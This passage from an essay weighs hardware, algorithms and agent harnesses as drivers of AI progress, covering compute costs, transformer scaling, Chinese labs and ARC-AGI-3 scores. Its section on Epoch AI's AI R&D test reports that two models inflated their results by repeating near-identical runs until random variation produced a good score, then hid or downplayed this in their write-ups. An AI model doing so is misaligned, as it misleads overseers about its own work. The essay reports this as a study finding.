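| Year | Speed of each computer | Computers needed | Cost at today's prices |
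|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 MIPS | 3.2 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1997 | 100 MIPS | 32 million | $65 billion |

The Apollo programme cost about $270 billion at today's prices. A project on that scale could have bought GPT-3's computation in about 1995, a quarter of a century before OpenAI did. A budget the size of Strategic Computing's, $2.7 billion, would have been enough by the early 2000s.

These are the earliest possible dates. Nobody in 1995 could have connected tens of millions of personal computers well enough to train one network, and Moravec could not even make good use of a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. A real project would have needed special machines and years to develop them.

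An earlier project would also have needed text, but a sponsor could have paid people to type out existing books. MIT FutureTech argues that large collections of text depended on hardware too, because they came from the internet and cheap home computers, and that producing so much writing by hand would be extremely expensive. But GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are about 225 billion words. At 50 words a minute, typing them would take 75 million hours, or about 37,500 typists working for a year. At $20 an hour, this would cost $1.5 billion, a small part of an Apollo-sized budget.

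So by the mid-1990s the sponsor could probably have bought both the computation and the text, but would still have needed a method to turn them into something like GPT-3.

### Chess on a 1994 personal computer

Chess shows how much a better method can help. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how well a modern chess program would play on old computers. Hippke used Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that, like Deep Blue, searches through possible moves. It played 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and a range of older programs. Hippke imitated a slower computer by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine.

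Stockfish needed 68 MIPS to play at Garry Kasparov's level under the conditions of the 1997 match, and a 486 personal computer from 1994 could run at 70. Moravec calculated that an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, or 44,000 times as much as Stockfish. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the progress in methods, because Deep Blue relied on special chips that made a simple search very fast. Hippke compared Stockfish with the best ordinary programs of each period and found that better methods reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

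With the right program, a home computer could have beaten Kasparov in 1994, three years before IBM's supercomputer did. McCarthy's claim that old computers were fast enough if people knew how to program them was therefore correct for chess, at least for computers of that year.

But Moravec's reply to McCarthy also holds up. Stockfish's developers improved it largely by trial and error, and volunteers lent computers to test each proposed change over thousands of games. A programmer with one 486 could not have done this. Chess is an unusually easy subject for such experiments, since the program that wins more games is better.

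Hippke kept the computer's memory constant, which may make the older machines look better than they were. He also found that Stockfish's advantage shrank on computers slower than the 486, because no method can do much with very little computation. Slow hardware reduced the performance of Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, more than that of Stockfish. On a 200 MHz Pentium, Leela needed about twice as much computation to play equally well.

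### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

The usual estimate is that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so that a developer in 2023 could match a 2012 system with one 22,000th of the computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small transformer and replaced its modern features with older ones, such as an earlier way of representing word order. Most of these features improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that many language researchers used before 2017. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying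 the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

Other research suggested gains from changes they had not tested: a factor of two for networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, three for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these, the combined factor was only about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

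Their answer was that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and measured how well they predicted text. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted the error that they estimated would always remain. The rest fell with training compute C approximately as follows:

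transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as computation increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much at a higher level of performance.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of a typical notable training run in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Dividing computation better between the size of the network and the amount of text adds a further factor of 3.7. Under a rule published in 2022, which calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's computation would have been better used on a network less than a third as large, trained on more than three times as much text. All the other changes contribute a factor of 2.6, which brings the combined factor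 to about 3,360.

Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of this gain. The usual estimate is still 6.5 times the reconstructed total. Better data may explain some of the difference.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and 40 tokens of text for each. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it took

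6 × 2.9 × 10⁷ × 1.16 × 10⁹ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The 2023 estimate is for runs about 65,000 times as large. A slight error in how fast either curve falls would change the estimate greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less careful method gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million.

Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers, and far less time on large LSTMs. With the same effort, LSTMs might have done better. The total is therefore very uncertain. It is more certain that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, since it did so within the range of the experiments.

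Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports similar results from different tests. In a network of 165 million parameters, his team combined three improvements that work at any scale, which together were worth a factor of about 3.5. Drawing on earlier research, he estimates that improvements that need a lot of computation, mainly the transformer and its variants, are worth a factor of 10 to 50 or more.

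These results also make it harder to compare hardware with algorithms in the Biological Anchors debate. If training runs had stopped growing in 2020, some of the measured progress in algorithms would not have happened either, because it came from larger runs making better use of the transformer.

### Ideas that need fast computers

The curves allow a guess at what the sponsors of earlier decades would have got for their money. Suppose that someone in 2012 had spent 10²⁶ FLOP on an LSTM. The remaining error would have been

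39.7 × (10²⁶)^−0.067 ≈ 0.72,

which a modern transformer reaches with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. That lies between the amounts OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. An Apollo-sized project in the mid-1990s, with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have matched a modern transformer trained with about 3 × 10²⁰, which is less than GPT-2 took. (Two German researchers published the LSTM in 1997, so the sponsor would have been slightly early even for that.) These numbers extend the curves much further than Gundlach and colleagues did, and may be badly wrong. They still suggest that a huge budget without the transformer would have bought an impressive program for its time, and nothing close to AGI.

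One idea, the transformer, accounts for 72 per cent of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale, and all the small refinements together account for much less, which is good evidence for the missing-idea explanation. MIT FutureTech plays down the role of ideas, pointing out that Shannon was predicting text in 1948, that Frank Rosenblatt invented a simple neural network in 1957, and that several people discovered early versions of modern training methods before they became popular in the 1980s. This history is a good argument that researchers had the foundations early, but it does not show that they had everything they needed.

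However, the transformer would have been of little use on the computers of 1985. The two curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM does better. A 1-MIPS computer needs about four months to do that many operations. Someone who thought of the transformer in 1985 and spent four months testing it would probably have found it no better than the alternative and given it up. Nobody has tested whether the curves hold for such small runs, but the measured advantage was shrinking towards the lower end of the experiments.

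An idea can be missing because computers are too slow to show its value. Moravec argued in 1978 that slow computers hold up the search for good programs because each test takes too long. Gundlach and colleagues' results show that a small test can also give the wrong answer even when the idea is right. A list of the ideas that the field lacked in 1985 therefore does not explain the delay by itself, because we also need to know when anyone could have recognised them.

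Tom Davidson objected that researchers can use smaller experiments to predict how an idea will perform at large scale. Josephson replied that what leading laboratories now call small experiments can use dozens or hundreds of H100s, a vast amount of computing power by the standards of a few years ago or of independent researchers. Both points seem right, and Gundlach and colleagues' curves are an example of the approach Davidson describes. But a researcher still has to run experiments large enough for the better method to start outperforming the others, and has to suspect that it will.

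These studies are also limited as evidence about missing ideas. They examine improvements that the field adopted while its computers were becoming faster and its budgets larger. Such a field naturally keeps ideas that work well with more computation, but other ideas might work well with very little. The human brain seems to learn from far less text than GPT-3 did, so such a method probably exists, and these experiments don't show that it would have needed the computers of 2020.

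### Chinese laboratories

American export controls have created something like a natural experiment, because they restrict Chinese companies' access to the best chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined satellite pictures of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) imply slightly less, the equivalent of 81,000 H100s against 1.5 million. Huawei will also produce about 25 times less computing power in total than Nvidia, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

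Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than this suggests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of models whose weights (parameters) anyone can download, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when it came out a month earlier.

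The training compute of leading language models grows about fivefold a year. A laboratory with a fourteenth of the leaders' computing power, using the same methods, should therefore be behind by

log(14) ÷ log(5) ≈ 1.6 years.

A 93-day lag corresponds to only about a 1.5-fold difference in training compute. Either the Chinese laboratories use compute far more efficiently, or they have more of it than Huawei's sites suggest, or they get help that chip counts don't capture.

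DeepSeek has some good ideas of its own. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for a version of Llama 3.1. According to Josephson, DeepSeek did this by improving the model's design and the arithmetic used in training in several ways, though the most important improvements work best at large scale.

Money and computers do not guarantee good models either. Amazon runs some of the world's largest data centres, but Raschka found that the company's new Ergo model was 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

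The size of the lag depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models in 2026 lag by four months on average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for computer security, where the best open model was also Chinese. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. But even ten months is only half the lag that the difference in hardware predicts.

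The biggest problem with this natural experiment is that Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad, so Huawei's data centres are a poor guide to the computing power behind Kimi. ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites a South China Morning Post report that such remote access provides the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and will provide 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Huawei's site. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable.

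Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* how Chinese companies have also used smuggled Nvidia chips and trained their models on the answers of leading American ones. Training on a rival's answers saves a lot of computation, because the rival has already done the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. Even without those answers, a laboratory that follows others can see which methods worked and skip many of the failed experiments. Staying three months behind the leader may therefore take much less computing power than leading.

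So the Chinese results are only weak evidence that clever methods can replace hardware. A better test may have begun in November 2026, when the American government and AI companies moved to cut off all three kinds of help at once. Parekh suggests that the American lead could grow to nine months. If it grows to closer to two years, Chinese laboratories were probably relying heavily on foreign chips and models. If it stays at a few months, their own methods must be making up for a lot of hardware.

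## Agents assembled from models, memory and tools

Laboratories can also improve a model's results by changing the software around it, without retraining the model. In 2026 such changes raised several models' scores on a test of general reasoning from under half to nearly full marks. People were again combining a memory, a set of tools and a way of choosing actions, as the designers of Soar and CALO had, but now one of the parts was a language model that could already do much of what the whole system was meant to do.

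### The loop around the model

A language model takes in text, produces text and stops. An agent harness is the software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can keep working on a task. Harnesses differ, but most of them do roughly this:

1. The harness puts together a text containing the task, a description of the tools, the history so far and any saved notes.
2. It sends the text to the model, which replies with an answer or with a request to use a tool, such as running a program.
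3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the history.
4. The model saves whatever it may need later, often in files. It can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and when a long task fills this up, the harness has to delete old text or replace it with a summary.
5. The harness or the model checks the work, for example by running a test or by having a second copy of the model look for mistakes.
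6. The cycle starts again, until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such agent, which plays puzzle games whose rules it has to discover. The agent tests each guess about the rules with a short series of actions. It writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs into files, which remain after the context window fills up. The model's parameters don't change during a game, so everything the agent learns is in its files and its current context.

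Soar ran a similar cycle, and its working memory served roughly the same purpose as the context window. But a Soar agent depended on the rules people had given it, while a language model can usually suggest something to try before anyone writes a rule.

### Games without instructions

Frieder's agent was an entry in a contest based on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player gets a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level in no more actions than that median. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent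 on the published games.

In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The result puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

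Some invented numbers show how wasteful this is. Suppose that working out a game's rules takes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and choosing a move takes 200. Over 200 moves, a model that has to start afresh each time produces

200 × (3,000 + 200) = 640,000 tokens,

while one that remembers the rules produces

3,000 + 200 × 200 = 43,000 tokens.

The forgetful model may also reach a different conclusion about the rules each time, and then it can't follow any plan for long.

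OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old text when the context window fills up. With both on, Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize answered that it uses one setup for all models to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a reasonable way to find which model performs best with a minimal setup, but it doesn't measure how well a model can play. Since September ARC Prize has published two scores. One uses its standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other uses the "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

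In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapter. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the two setups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next.

### One model, several harnesses

Researchers have since tried other ways of improving the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and plan moves inside the program before making them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4 per cent with Schema. The researchers reran games that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raises the overall score slightly but can't account for a rise from 13 per cent.

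*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for several newer models, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives the higher of the two for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard harness | Other harness | What the other harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (published games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | Keeps reasoning, summarises old text |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (published games) | 13.3% | 95.4% | Schema: writes the rules as a program and tests it |
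| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Provider adapter |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | Provider adapter |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Provider adapter |

Claude Opus 5 made a similarly large jump, from 30.2 per cent in the standard harness to 99.95 per cent in an open-source one, according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

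More computation did not make up for poor memory. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting cost $26,098 to run and scored 62.7 per cent. With the adapter and the effort setting at "none", it cost $23,457 and scored 96.7 per cent. At that setting the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain presumably came from a better record of the game. Weak hardware doesn't explain the lower score.

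The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, though. Even with its reasoning kept and old text summarised, Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, while its successor, Astra, scored almost 100 with much the same setup. Sol's score is for the published games and Astra's is for unpublished ones, on which Sol had done worse, so the improvement between the two models is probably larger than these figures suggest.

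### Whether the integration problem is back

A 30-point gap between two arrangements of the same model looks like good evidence for the integration explanation. The model could play the games, and the memory it needed was easy to build, but the two were badly connected.

The connection was easy to repair, however. OpenAI needed only two settings, and Schema appeared within weeks of Sol's release, whereas OpenCog's developers had spent a decade on theirs. OpenAI trains its models to reason before acting and keeps that reasoning in the history, so the adapter mostly restored the conditions the model was trained in. Training had already fitted the model to one kind of memory, and the standard harness gave it another. This supports both Goertzel's view that the parts of a mind have to fit closely and his critics' view that training produces most of that fit.

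Models also now depend less on a good harness. The best score with the standard harness rose from 7.8 per cent in early July to 62.7 per cent in September and 81.2 per cent in November.

These agents have even begun to build their own components. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against the game. Thórisson had argued in 2012 that a general system would have to develop its own architecture because people could not design one by hand. Astra did something like this on a very small scale, with the advantage of quick feedback from the game on whether each new part worked.

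Frieder concludes that top scores come from many complementary choices and "not from any single component", which is closer to the old integration explanation. His agent scored 75.6 per cent on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours without internet access. But much of his engineering went into fitting a 176-billion-parameter model onto that card. A laboratory with a data centre could skip this work, so some of the apparent difficulty of integration came from weak hardware.

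Joining very different parts can still help. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules. On ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of still pictures, it solved 13.3 per cent of the published puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous year's contest with 24 per cent, it reached 31.5 per cent. The percentages come from different sets of puzzles, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. All of these scores are far below the roughly 95 per cent that the largest language models reach on ARC-AGI-2.

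Outside these games, it is often impossible to tell how much the harness contributes. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores GPT-6 Astra at 67 points for programming in OpenAI's harness, Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 70 in Anthropic's, Claude Code. These scores don't show which company has the better model. A fair test would run both models in both harnesses, though each would probably still do best in the one its developers had trained it for.

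### Work with no score at the end

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather background information and use tools, and people graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65 per cent.

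*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models in November. None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results and GPT-6.2 Astra had just scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

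The average can be 82 per cent with no task up to standard because one serious mistake can make a mostly good report unusable. Similarly, a system of 20 components can fail because of one of them.

In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. A harness can easily make a model try again, but deciding which attempt to keep is difficult. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

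A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose an attempt is good with probability *p*, and a checker accepts good work with probability *a* and bad work with probability *b*. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the final result is good with probability

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b).

With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this is 90 per cent. If the checker is so biased towards the agent's work that b = 0.8, the figure falls to 53 per cent, and the extra attempts have gained almost nothing.

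In ARC-AGI-3, it is clear whether a level has ended, so *b* is close to zero and repeated attempts work extremely well. When a model chooses the main finding of a report, the only readily available checker is another model with the same poor judgement. Calling this a lack of computing power would be misleading, because making a thousand bad decisions about which draft to keep is no better than making one. Better integration would help if it brought in a different kind of checker, such as a person or an experiment. Otherwise, the problem is that the models lack the ability to judge which finding matters most.

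### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. People had recently published such a method, SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen it. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to do everything from coming up with the idea to analysing the results.

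On a generous estimate, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for that and excluding gains from repeated runs, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent. Even this smaller improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A harness could prevent this by keeping the final test hidden or by averaging over all the runs, but neither change would make the models succeed at the task.

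The models had trouble carrying out an existing idea, so a lack of ideas doesn't fully explain their results. Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training still fell short of the published result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The test covers only one invention, and the models might have done better on another.

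*TasteVal*, a study by Jaffe and Sherburn from the same month, reached a much more favourable result. It separated choosing experiments from running them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

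The models in the two studies were different, but the trend allows a rough comparison. A factor of 2.3 takes

log₂(2.3) × 3 ≈ 3.6 months.

Opus 5.5 came out in late September, so the best models would have matched the experts in early June, when Fable 5 came out. If this is about right, poor choice of experiments does not obviously explain Fable 5's failure. Fable 5 may have been good enough at each stage of research when someone else handled the others, but unable to keep a whole project on course. That would be an integration problem, though in the agent's behaviour rather than in how its components are connected. Alternatively, inventing a method may require an ability that choosing efficient experiments does not.

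These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Notes in place of learning

Employees at Epoch AI have usually spent months learning what their colleagues consider important. An agent with a notes file can record some of this, such as that reports need a summary, and reread the note before writing the next report. Judgement about which findings matter is harder to put into words, and people seem to acquire it mostly through practice and correction. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory in 2025 because experience did not change it in this lasting way.

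Alexis Fox and her co-authors tried a more thorough record in the ARC Prize contest. Faisal reports that their agent keeps a complete history of everything it has seen and done, and searches it with programs it writes itself. The work won first prize for a paper. The method works well in a game whose whole history is a list of grids and moves. The record of a year of office work would be far bigger and messier, and an agent would need to recognise which old episode is relevant before it could search for it.

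An inability to learn from experience could plausibly explain the poor results on staff work, but nobody has shown that it does. Epoch AI could test this by giving a model a year of past reports with the editors' corrections, once as files to search and once as training data. If the files were enough, the problem would be how to assemble existing parts. If only training helped, agents would need a safe and affordable way to keep learning while they work, which is much closer to a missing idea.

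### What Google DeepMind credited

In October Google DeepMind reported that AI had not noticeably sped up its research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the laboratory's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon did better than the trend, which the laboratory credited to more computing power and organisational investment. That favours the hardware and funding explanations, though better integration among staff perhaps helped a little.

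About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If people spent as long on those changes as before, dropping out of the other 12 per cent would speed up the work by only

1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14 times.

Steering is presumably quicker than writing code, so the real saving must have been larger. Since progress didn't speed up, writing code was probably not what limited it. The limit was more likely the time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

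Koray Kavukcuoglu, another leader of the laboratory, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in The News International, reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if something changed in the autumn, or if AI helped the laboratory release models more often without making each one a bigger advance. For the period up to October, the measured index is better evidence than his impression.

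### What people now think is missing

Greg Brockman of OpenAI said AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, noted that when he said this, his colleague Jakub Pachocki called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted, a more modest claim. ARC Prize regards Astra as a major advance but does not call it AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, takes a position in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes him as calling that model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is brilliant at some things and poor at others. Mollick's description fits Epoch AI's results better than Brockman's does.

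Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closest to saying that more scale will suffice. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI gets predictably better at almost every measurable mental skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. That claim covers only measurable skills, and the shortfalls at Epoch AI were in work that is hard to score. Still, Fable's rise from 65 to 82 per cent between two rounds a few weeks apart is a reason not to be too confident that he is wrong, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of that rise came from scale.

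Zeng and colleagues, like Frieder, stress better assembly, and their results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to dispute. Goertzel has for decades held the more ambitious view that assembly can create general intelligence from parts that lack it. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that a good harness brings out abilities a model already has, but it gives much less support to Goertzel's view.

Others still expect AGI to need new ideas. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models generalise far worse than people do. ARC Prize (2025) also thought that AGI needed new ideas, but correctly predicted that loops in which a system repeatedly revises its answers would push AI reasoning further in 2026.

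Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he felt vindicated by the notes Astra made during the games, which recorded positions and rules in a compact notation, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The notes do show that symbols are useful, but Astra made up the notation as it played, which counts against the view that designers have to build symbols in. Marcus also expected the model to do best where answers can be verified and to struggle with open-ended work, and Epoch AI's tests over the next two months matched this prediction.

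ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require people or machines to come up with their own ideas. This is close to what Deutsch thinks machines can't do. Scoring those ideas will also be much harder than checking whether a level has ended.
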